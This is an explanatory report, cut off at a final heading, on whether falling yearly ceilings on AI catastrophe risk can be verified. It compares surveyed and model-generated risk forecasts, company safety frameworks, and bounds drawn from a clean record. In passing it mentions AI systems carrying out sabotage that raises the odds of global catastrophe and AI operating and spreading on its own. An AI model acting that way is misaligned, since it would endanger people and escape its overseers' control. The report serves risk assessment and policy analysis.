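# Whether declining ceilings on AI catastrophe risk can be verified

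## Declining risk ceilings and what it means to verify one

An annual risk ceiling is the highest probability of a stated catastrophe that a rule permits in a given year. A declining schedule is a series of these ceilings that falls fast enough for their sum, the risk budget, to be finite. The idea grew out of work on existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover. Applied to AI, a schedule would cap the yearly probability that AI systems cause such a catastrophe and lower the cap every year.

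A schedule of declining ceilings can be written in a few lines of arithmetic, but it is much harder to verify whether anyone keeps to it. This is because the ceilings soon fall far below any probability anyone has measured for an event that has never happened.

### Why the ceilings have to fall

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe stayed at one in 1,000 every year. Humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a century, a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years, and about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. If the annual risk were one in 10,000 instead, the chance of survival would fall in the same way but take ten times as long.

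In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that because no society can reduce the risk to zero, humanity should set "a strict risk budget" for its entire future and treat it as a nonrenewable resource. In Ord's example, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average if the risk stayed at 1% per century. If the risk instead fell by a tenth each century, from 1% to 0.9% to 0.81% and so on, humanity would have a just over 90% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

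The general rule behind this example comes from survival analysis. The economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, plot the hazard rate, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, as a curve. The area under the curve is the cumulative hazard, and

probability of survival = e^(−cumulative hazard).

A cumulative hazard of 0.1 leaves a 90% chance of survival, and a cumulative hazard of 1 leaves 37%. If the cumulative hazard is infinite, the chance of surviving forever is zero. When it is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe, so the ceilings in a schedule can be added up to get the schedule's budget.

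The ceilings must fall towards zero fast enough for their sum to stay finite. Ceilings of one in 1,000, one in 2,000, one in 3,000 and so on fall too slowly. Their sum grows without limit, although it reaches only about 1.4% after a million years. Dividing by the square of the year instead gives one in 1,000, one in 4,000, one in 9,000 and so on, which add up to about 1.6 in 1,000. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safety tools cut the hazard in proportion to the square of time, while advancing technology raises it. The total hazard is finite if the danger from technology grows more slowly than time, but if it grows faster, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain, even though the safety tools are equally good in both cases.

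A hypothetical schedule shows how soon the ceilings get small. It sets the ceiling on the risk of AI-caused existential catastrophe at one in 1,000 in year 1 and halves it every year. These numbers are only an illustration, not a recommendation, and don't come from any law or company policy.

| Year | Ceiling for the year | Budget used so far (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 2,000 | 1.50 |
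| 4 | 1 in 8,000 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 1 in 16,000 | 1.94 |
| 11 | 1 in 1,024,000 | just under 2 |
| 21 | about 1 in a billion | just under 2 |

The annual ceilings add up to a total risk of two in 1,000. The ceiling drops below one in 10,000 in year 5 and below one in a million in year 11. The first five years account for 97% of the total, but the later ceilings still matter because they cover so many years. If the real risk stayed at one in 10,000 a year from year 5 onwards, it would add another two in 1,000 every 20 years.

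A gentler rule than halving would leave more time, but only up to a point. If the ceilings never rise, the ceiling in year 20 can be at most a twentieth of the budget, because the 19 ceilings before it are at least as large. With a budget of two in 1,000, the ceiling must therefore be one in 10,000 or less by year 20 under any such schedule. A gentle enough schedule could delay reaching one in a million for up to 2,000 years, so the very tiny ceilings in the table follow mostly from the choice to halve.

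For comparison, Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the risk of human extinction from natural causes is below one in 870,000 a year. The estimate is based on the long record of natural catastrophes and on how long other mammal species have lasted. The illustrative schedule falls below that figure in year 11.

A schedule prescribes a decline in risk, but philosophers and economists disagree about whether to expect one. Ord was fairly hopeful, because some measures, such as better institutions, lower the risk in many later periods at once, and because the stock of dangerous new technologies may run out. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, so risk may rise at first and later fall. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that there isn't good support for what he calls the "time of perils"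 hypothesis, the belief that risk is high now but will soon drop to a very low level. In his simplest model, a constant risk of 20% per century gives an expected future of only four centuries, compared with nearly a thousand centuries at 0.1%. This disagreement can be a reason to have a schedule, since a decline that can't be counted on may have to be enforced. However, the schedule may require a decline that nobody knows how to achieve.

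### A risk, an estimate and a demonstration

Saying that the world complies with the year-5 ceiling of one in 16,000 could mean that the true risk is below the ceiling, that someone has estimated that it is, or that someone has demonstrated that it is, to a stated standard of evidence. Verifying the ceiling means producing that demonstration. A low true risk or a low estimate is not sufficient, because AI systems could be very safe without anyone being able to show it, and a careful analyst could estimate the risk at one in a million and be wrong.

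For an aircraft part that fails now and then, the "true risk" is close to a long-run frequency, which engineers can estimate by counting failures. Human extinction can happen only once, so it has no such frequency. Its true risk is something like the probability that an observer who knew all the relevant facts would assign. Some philosophers would doubt that any such number exists, but an estimate can still be better or worse informed, which is enough to distinguish it from a demonstration.

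Uncertainty about a risk can come from randomness in the world or from lack of knowledge. A fair die has a one in six chance of landing on six, and no amount of studying it will tell anyone what the next throw will be. Risk analysts call this aleatory uncertainty. If the die may be loaded, the chance itself is also uncertain, but people could learn a good deal about it from a few hundred throws. This is epistemic uncertainty. A risk ceiling limits the chance itself, and estimates of that chance range more widely the less people know about it. People know little about the chance of an AI catastrophe, and current estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

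An analyst can summarize uncertainty about a risk in several ways, and the results can differ widely. Suppose the analyst has ten models of how an AI catastrophe might happen and finds them equally credible. Nine give an annual risk of one in a million, and the tenth gives one in 1,000.

The median, which the true risk is equally likely to be above or below, is one in a million in this case. The mean, or probability-weighted average, is about one in 10,000, nearly all of it from the one alarming model. Both are central estimates, single figures meant to represent the whole range. An upper bound is a figure that the analyst is, say, 95% confident the true risk does not exceed. Here it is one in 1,000, because the analyst gives the alarming model a 10% chance of being right. The error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median, is 1,000.

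The median is below the year-5 ceiling by a factor of about 60. The mean is above the ceiling, and the upper bound exceeds it by a factor of 16. The state of the world and the analyst's beliefs are the same in all three comparisons.

Statisticians construct upper bounds in two main ways. A 95% confidence bound comes from a procedure that, over many repeated uses, gives a figure at or above the true value at least 95% of the time. A 95% credible bound is the figure that the true value has a 95% probability of falling below, given the analyst's prior beliefs and the evidence. With either method, the verification limit is the lowest upper bound on annual risk that the available evidence can support at a stated confidence. If a ceiling is set below that limit, the actual risk may well be within it, but nobody can verify this at that confidence with the available evidence.

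### What AI rules require in late 2026

Some industries have had numerical risk limits for decades. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives the standard examples. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

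No law or company framework in force in late 2026 appears to set a yearly probability ceiling for an AI catastrophe. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which require safeguards once a model can do a specified thing. A risk threshold would instead state a probability and a severity of harm. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate.

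European rules take a similar approach. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act, requires developers of the most advanced models to sort each major risk into measurable tiers. They must define the tiers by what models can do, and may add estimates of risk. They must also leave a safety margin for the limits of their own assessments, which accounts for uncertainty without quantifying it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, though they must state this in advance.

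California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition gives exact figures for severity but describes probability only as "material". According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, the law has developers publish their own capability thresholds. Any numerical ceiling on risk must specify which catastrophe it covers, because a sensible ceiling for an event with 50 victims would make no sense for extinction.

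Company policies come closer to the language of probability but set no numerical limit. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, says that developers of sufficiently capable and widely trusted systems should make "a strong argument" that those systems will not carry out sabotage leading to "substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". It gives no figure for those odds or for the strength of the argument. Anthropic also publishes regular Risk Reports, which it describes as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. Readers can learn how large the company thinks the risk is, but they have no stated limit to compare it with.

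Earlier versions of the policy did contain a limit of sorts, a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept risks "below acceptable levels". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe how the February 2026 rewrite removed that language. One of the company's reasons was that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so triggered very costly measures. A developer that had to stop whenever its risk estimate exceeded a numerical ceiling would have the same incentive to estimate low.

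OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, goes further in one respect, since the company says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from several kinds of risk. But the framework's tiers describe capabilities, and it gives no number for the "acceptable levels" that decide whether OpenAI deploys a model. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A risk ceiling would apply the same upper-bound reasoning to risk instead of capabilities.

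*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), the broadest survey of these documents, scored twelve company frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Every framework scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. Meta scored highest with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. The scores measure what companies had written down, not how safely they behaved. Several companies specified a severity of harm. xAI, for instance, named more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack. But none combined a severity with a probability. Anthropic and OpenAI have since issued new documents, which don't supply the probability either. Stelling and colleagues explain that this gap matters because outsiders can see a standard weaken over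 time only if somebody stated it in the first place.

One proposal to fill the gap came in 2024, when the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended stating limits as absolute risk. Its *Responsible Scaling* gave the example of a 0.01% chance (one in 10,000) of a biological catastrophe caused by AI. The ceiling in the illustrative schedule falls below that level in year 5. A ceiling on the world's total risk would still have to be divided among companies. The European chapter's drafters assumed that its duties would apply to only about five to fifteen companies. If ten of them split the year-5 ceiling evenly, each would have to keep its own contribution below one in 160,000.

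If a legislature wrote a schedule like this into law anyway, its regulator would need to know whether the ceiling applies to a central estimate of the risk or to an upper bound that accounts for uncertainty. The regulator would also need to know whether a ceiling still constrains anyone once it is smaller than the uncertainty about the risk.

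## How far apart current estimates of AI catastrophe risk are

Nobody can measure the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe directly, so a regulator checking a ceiling would have to start from estimates. Few are yearly figures. Most give the chance that some event will happen by a date such as 2050, and the events and dates vary, so comparing the estimates requires converting them first.

If P is the chance of the event over T years, and the risk is the same every year, the yearly risk is

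r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

For small risks, the average annual risk is very nearly the total probability P divided by the number of years T. A 2% chance over 24.6 years, for example, comes to about 0.08% a year, or one in 1,200. Because this is an average, a risk that starts near zero and climbs steeply can have the same annual figure as one that never changes.

### The main estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and machines predict events, surveys a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the panel, which is usually called LEAP. The institute also puts its questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

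The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey held from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Their forecasts, published in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), were 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 2030 forecast averages one in 1,500 a year over the 4.6 years from the middle of the survey to the end of 2030. The 2050 and 2100 forecasts have similar annual averages, one in 1,200 and one in 1,500.

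The experts also forecast the chance of the catastrophe by 2030 under two scenarios. In the slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median forecast was 0.08%, or one in 5,700 a year. In the rapid scenario, where AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the median was 1%, or one in 460 a year.

In September 2026 the institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard of forecasts by four leading language models: GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Its main forecast is the median of the four models' forecasts. The event being forecast is again the death of at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. On 10 September the median probability was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the individual forecasts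 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

These forecasts imply that the annual risk rises, whereas a declining schedule would require it to fall. Subtracting each forecast from the next gives a risk of one in 10,000 for the first year, about one in 700 a year from then until the end of 2030, and about one in 350 a year over the following two decades.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the most alarming survey figures. The figures come from a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts in late 2025, in which participants saw one another's anonymous answers and could revise their own. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would cause catastrophic harm within five years, assuming nobody took additional measures against them. They gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance, which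 is 4.7% a year, or one in 21. They gave 17 other risks at least a 10% chance. The risks overlap, so these figures can't be added up.

Saeri and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the panel's average answer of 21.5%. The interval describes uncertainty about that average, so its top end is not an upper bound on risk of the kind a regulator might use. A larger panel would narrow the interval even if its members disagreed just as much or were all wrong. The researchers describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

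The estimate that drew the most public attention came from Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic. In September 2026 he wrote that AI could kill all humans, adding "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade" (quoted in Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). A 10% chance over ten years averages about 1% a year, or one in 95. But Hubinger also said that current risks are low, according to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*. If the first five years carried no risk, the next five would have to average 2.1% a year to reach the same total.

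Similar gaps appeared in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risk. The participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to the researcher Rose Hadshar. The median superforecaster gave AI a one in a million chance of causing human extinction by 2030. But the standard deviation of the superforecasters' answers was 2.6 percentage points, so at least one of them must have said several percent.

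The institute followed this up in the spring of 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree try to work out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were skeptical, most of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing about the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years) by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptical group's rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The final medians differ by a factor of about 170.

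The table shows the conversions, rounded to two figures. Dates such as 2030 mean the end of that year.

| Estimate | Event | Stated chance | Years | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, mid-2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people | 0.3% by 2030 | 4.6 | 1 in 1,500 |
| LEAP experts | same | 2% by 2050 | 24.6 | 1 in 1,200 |
| LEAP, slow AI progress | same | 0.08% by 2030 | 4.6 | 1 in 5,700 |
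| LEAP, rapid AI progress | same | 1% by 2030 | 4.6 | 1 in 460 |
| AIRO models, September 2026 | AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of people | 0.01% in 12 months | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| AIRO models | same | 0.47% by 2030 | 4.3 | 1 in 910 |
| AIRO models | same | 6% by 2050 | 24.3 | 1 in 390 |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 21.5% in five years | 5 | 1 in 21 |
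| Hubinger, September 2026 | all humans killed | over 10% in ten years | 10 | over 1 in 95 |
| Concerned group, 2023 | existential catastrophe | 20% by 2100 | 77.6 | 1 in 350 |
| Skeptical group, 2023 | same | 0.12% by 2100 | 77.6 | 1 in 65,000 |

### Where the spread comes from

Some of the spread exists only because people are answering different questions. In the LEAP survey, the same experts also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, which averages 3.9% a year. That is nearly 50 times the yearly average for a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity over the same period.

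It also makes the Delphi result less surprising. Saeri and colleagues counted an event as catastrophic if it caused more than $100 billion in losses, more than a million deaths, or certain intangible harms such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The LEAP experts gave their smaller event a one in four chance of happening by 2031 if it happened at all. Multiplying the two medians gives roughly 16% by 2031, not far from the Delphi panel's 21.5%. The two panels may well have similar views of near-term risk, even though their headline figures for "catastrophe" are far apart.

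Public figures often leave the event they are estimating vague, whereas a legal ceiling would have to define it. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, points out that "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. Scribner says Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, but the Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's 25% as the chance of human extinction within a few decades.

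Even the LEAP and AIRO forecasts cover a different event from the illustrative schedule, which limits existential catastrophe. Humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people, so many disasters of that size would not be existential. AI could also permanently disempower humanity without killing that many people. The probability of one event is therefore neither a lower nor an upper bound on the probability of the other.

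Forecasters also differ in how fast they expect AI to advance. In the LEAP survey, the median risk was about 12 times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress for 2030, and five times as high for 2050. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, one of the few studies to collect yearly estimates directly, found a similar jump. Its median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. This part of the spread should shrink as people see what AI can do, without anyone having to settle an argument.

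The remaining disagreement, between people estimating the risk of the same event, is large. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) reanalyzed the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a 2023 survey question about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was 16.2%, so a regulator who used the mean instead of the median would more than triple the central estimate without any new evidence. The question had no deadline, so nobody can convert the answers into a yearly risk.

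Kauk then asked 241 language models the same question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers'. Kauk doubts that these answers are independent judgments, because 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and the models were probably trained on much of the same published material. Newer models' answers were closer together than older models' answers, possibly because newer models share more training data. AIRO may have the same problem. Four models trained on overlapping text provide less evidence than four separate forecasters, and the match between their estimates and those of human experts is weak confirmation if the experts' writing was in the training data.

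Estimates still differ when they concern the same event. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2050, the LEAP experts' median is 2%, the AIRO median is 6%, and the estimates from individual AIRO models differ by a factor of five. Medians hide the extremes, however. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration used the same definition and deadline, but their estimates differed by a factor of about 170, even after weeks of discussion in which each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well.

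The participants in that project also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI systems could operate and spread on their own. The organizers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group drew on what had happened to other species after humans arrived. The two sides were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years, with median estimates of 30% among the skeptics and 40% in the concerned group.

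Each forecaster is also unsure, and a single figure doesn't show how unsure. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 90% chance that advanced AI is easy to control, which would make the risk practically zero, and a 10% chance that it is very hard to control, which would make the risk 20%. The expert will answer 2%, and so will a colleague who is confident that the risk is exactly 2%. But the first expert's 95% upper bound is 20%, ten times the second's. Even if every LEAP expert had answered 2%, a regulator would not know whether any of them could rule out a risk of 20%.

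### Building an estimate from its parts

An analyst can break the path from hazard to harm into steps, estimate each step and multiply the estimates, instead of asking for one number. Engineers have long done this for nuclear plants. SaferAI, an AI risk management organization, has adapted the approach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it in nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

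One of their models concerns ransomware. Criminals in the middle of a five-level scale of skill break into a small company through software that is exposed to the internet, then steal and encrypt its data. The expected damage per year is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack.

An attack needs several steps, such as getting in, gaining wider access and encrypting the files, and it fails if any step fails. The analysts therefore calculate the chance of success by multiplying the chance of the first step by the chance of the second given the first, and so on.

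In an invented example, if 100 groups each made 20 attempts a year, and each attempt had a 5% chance of causing $200,000 in damage, the expected damage would be $20 million a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the total would rise about fivefold, to $101 million. Modest errors in estimating each factor can compound in the same way.

Murray and colleagues took the starting values from past incidents and reports, mostly from before criminals made wide use of AI. They then asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve a given test problem. Nine of the 43 experts they invited took part. Each expert made 50 judgments, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each judgment, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their level of confidence that the truth lay between those two values.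 The experts discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them.

To combine the answers, a computer repeatedly picked one expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplied the values. Using one expert at a time matters because someone who is pessimistic about one step may be pessimistic about all of them. If four factors each had an error factor of three and the errors were independent, the product would have an error factor of about nine (assuming bell-shaped uncertainty on a logarithmic scale). If the errors all went in the same direction, it would be 81.

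The researchers ran the same exercise with a language model playing five different experts. Its estimates of the steps' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, were up to 70% lower. After all the estimates were multiplied together, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk was more than ten times the language model's in some comparisons.

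The human experts' results were also very lopsided. The mean was above the interquartile range (the middle half of the simulated outcomes), so at least three quarters of the outcomes were below the mean. The width of an expert's range was also a poor guide to whether that expert was likely to be off. Experts far from the group's view ought to give wide ranges, but the correlation between width and distance from the group averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the experts.

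Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They see the main benefit as letting experts find exactly where they disagree. This is reasonable, because people can investigate a disagreement about the number of attackers, unlike one about "doom". But according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the general procedure, a single model can take up to a month of part-time work by experts with a rare mix of skills.

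The tenfold gap also arose in a favorable case, since ransomware attacks are frequent and leave records. A model of human extinction would have no past cases to supply its starting values, and nobody could be sure that it included every important path to extinction.

### Whether anyone can check forecasts this small

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. Some forecasters are very well calibrated. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test of forecasting skill. The institute cites this result as a reason to take the AIRO figures seriously.

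Skill at telling a 30% chance from a 60% chance is only limited evidence that someone can tell one in 1,000 from one in 10,000. The Brier score, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that never happens gets a penalty of 0.0001, and one who gives 0.01% gets 0.00000001. The forecasts differ a hundredfold, but both penalties are too small to noticeably affect the average over an ordinary set of questions.

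Testing such forecasts properly would require a great many of them. If a forecaster gives each of 10,000 unrelated events a one in 10,000 chance and is right, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens and a 37% chance that exactly one does. If the true risk is three times as high, there is still a 5% chance of none and a 15% chance of one. Seeing one event among 10,000 forecasts would therefore not rule out a threefold error, which could determine whether the risk is below a ceiling. Distinguishing the forecast risk from one three times as high with any confidence would take tens of thousands of resolved forecasts.

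Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't provide many independent tests. AIRO's models could produce a new 12-month forecast every day, but a year of those forecasts would cover heavily overlapping periods, so if no catastrophe happened, they would together count as little more than one success. Forecasts of extinction are also hard to check because nobody would survive to record a failure. Harford notes that waiting for the deadline, the usual way to judge a forecast, is "not wholly satisfactory" here.

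AIRO also covers smaller disasters, such as those causing 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and Harford sees an advantage in forecasting losses that people can observe. A forecaster who did badly on these would lose more credibility on extinction than one who did well would gain, because the step from a costly accident to the end of humanity depends on assumptions that the accidents don't test.

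### The dispute over quoting probabilities of doom

Some prominent researchers reject such numbers, though they occasionally give their own. Scribner reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of doom at 10% to 20% and told CNN that anyone giving such a probability is "just making a wild guess". Yann LeCun, another leading AI scientist, also calls any figure a wild guess, but says the chance should be well below that of nuclear holocaust. Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, puts the chance of doom at 99.99%.

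Harford, an economist and journalist, objects to the whole practice of making predictions. People make them to start conversations, attract attention or build a reputation, and a precise number can help with all of these without adding to anyone's knowledge. Even a correct forecast can leave out what matters. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but did not think hard about what kind of computers would provide it. Even a perfect forecast would have left the company unprepared for laptops.

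The usual reply is that people who have to act under uncertainty will rely on some probability whether or not they write it down. The mathematician Timothy Gowers accepts both the objection and the reply. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) claims to be far too uncertain to defend any particular view of the risk, but also argues that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save over eight million lives in expectation, which would surely make the work worthwhile.

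This is persuasive, but the calculation needs only the size of the reduction, so it works equally well whether the risk starts at 1% or 30%. A very rough estimate of the risk is therefore enough for deciding whether to spend money on safety. Several skeptics in the adversarial collaboration made a related point when they described their own forecasts as worryingly high. One saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that most of humanity dies, since both are plainly unacceptable.

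Hinton's guess can support the case for action, but verifying a ceiling requires more precision. Someone must be able to say whether this year's risk is above or below a figure such as one in 16,000, and his guess is useless for that. The critics are therefore right about the precision of these estimates, and the people who reply to them are right that rough estimates have other uses.

### The estimates against the ceilings

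The next table shows when each estimate first exceeds the ceiling in the illustrative schedule. The comparison is very rough because it assumes that each average yearly figure stays the same and treats the different events as interchangeable. It leaves out the Delphi figure because $100 billion in losses is far less severe than an existential catastrophe.

| Year | Ceiling | Estimates that first exceed it |
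|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | Hubinger (over 1 in 95), concerned group (1 in 350), AIRO to 2050 (1 in 390), LEAP with rapid progress (1 in 460), AIRO to 2030 (1 in 910) |
| 2 | 1 in 2,000 | LEAP to 2050 (1 in 1,200), LEAP to 2030 (1 in 1,500) |
| 3 | 1 in 4,000 | none |
| 4 | 1 in 8,000 | LEAP with slow progress (1 in 5,700) |
| 5 | 1 in 16,000 | AIRO for the next 12 months (1 in 10,000) |
| 6 | 1 in 32,000 | none |
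| 7 | 1 in 64,000 | none, but the skeptical group is almost level |
| 8 | 1 in 128,000 | skeptical group (1 in 65,000) |

In the first few years, whether the risk is within the ceiling depends on which estimate the regulator accepts. In year 1, the LEAP experts' overall forecast is within the ceiling and the AIRO average to 2030 is just over it, although the two differ by less than a factor of two. In year 5, the skeptical group's estimate is a quarter of the ceiling, while Hubinger's is at least 170 times the ceiling.

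From year 8 onwards, even the skeptics' estimate is above the ceiling. The forecasters were not predicting the risk under a schedule of declining ceilings, which would lower the risk if it worked. But to confirm that it had worked, a regulator would need evidence that the risk was lower than any estimate in the table, and opinions that differ this much can't provide it.

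## How small a risk testing and a clean record can prove

AI has not yet caused a catastrophe of the kind whose risk a declining schedule would cap. Each further year without one is evidence that doesn't rest on opinion, and tests of AI systems can add more. Simple arithmetic shows how small a risk either kind of evidence can prove.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the probability of catastrophe is p in every year, and the years are independent. The chance of t clean years in a row is then (1 − p)^t. A large p would make a long clean record surprising. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the record had only a 5% chance of happening:

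(1 − p)^t = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/t), or roughly 3/t.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. At 99% confidence it becomes 4.6.

Ten years without a catastrophe show, with 95% confidence, only that the risk is below 26% a year. If the risk were 26% a year, ten years would still pass without a catastrophe one time in 20. Showing that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without a catastrophe.

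Counting from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the world has had four clean years, which give an upper bound of 53% on the annual risk. Ruling out the average annual risk of one in 95 implied by Hubinger's forecast would take about 280 clean years, and ruling out the skeptical group's one in 65,000 would take about 195,000. The record therefore can't settle the disagreement among forecasters within anyone's lifetime.

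The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, which hardly anyone believes about AI. Whatever path the risk took, the chance of a clean record is e^(−cumulative hazard), which falls to 5% when the cumulative hazard reaches 3. A clean record of any length therefore shows, at 95% confidence, only that the yearly risks so far added up to less than about 3. The illustrative schedule allows a total of 0.002, which is 1,500 times smaller. Without the assumption of constant risk, the past record also puts no limit on next year's risk.

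### Why every declining schedule outruns the record

The bound from a clean record of t years falls as 3/t. A schedule of ceilings with a finite budget has to fall faster, because if the ceilings never rise and their sum is finite, t times the ceiling in year t shrinks towards zero (a standard result about infinite series).

If the declining ceilings have a finite sum, then t times the ceiling in year t must shrink towards zero as t grows. There are at least t/2 ceilings from year t/2 to year t, and none is smaller than the ceiling in year t, so they add up to at least t/2 times that ceiling. Because the total is finite, the sum of all the ceilings from year t/2 onwards shrinks towards zero as t grows. So t/2 times the ceiling in year t also shrinks towards zero, and so does t times the ceiling, which is twice as large.

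Every such schedule therefore eventually falls below 3/t, and the gap keeps widening. The ceiling in year t can be at most the budget divided by t, so any budget below 95%, which includes any sensible one, keeps the ceiling below the bound in every year. The table compares the ceiling and the bound for the illustrative schedule.

| Clean years | 95% upper bound from the record | Ceiling that year | Bound divided by ceiling |
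|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1 in 1,000 | 950 |
| 2 | 78% | 1 in 2,000 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 45% | 1 in 16,000 | 7,200 |
| 10 | 26% | 1 in 512,000 | 130,000 |
| 20 | 14% | 1 in 524 million | 73 million |

Halving the ceilings makes the gap grow very quickly, but lowering them more slowly doesn't close it. If the ceiling is one in 1,000 divided by the square of the year number, the bound from a clean record is about 30,000 times the ceiling after ten years and 300,000 times after 100. With ceilings of one in 1,000, one in 2,000, one in 3,000 and so on, the bound would stay about 3,000 times the ceiling. But the sum of those ceilings is infinite, so they don't limit the total risk.

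### Starting from a prior belief

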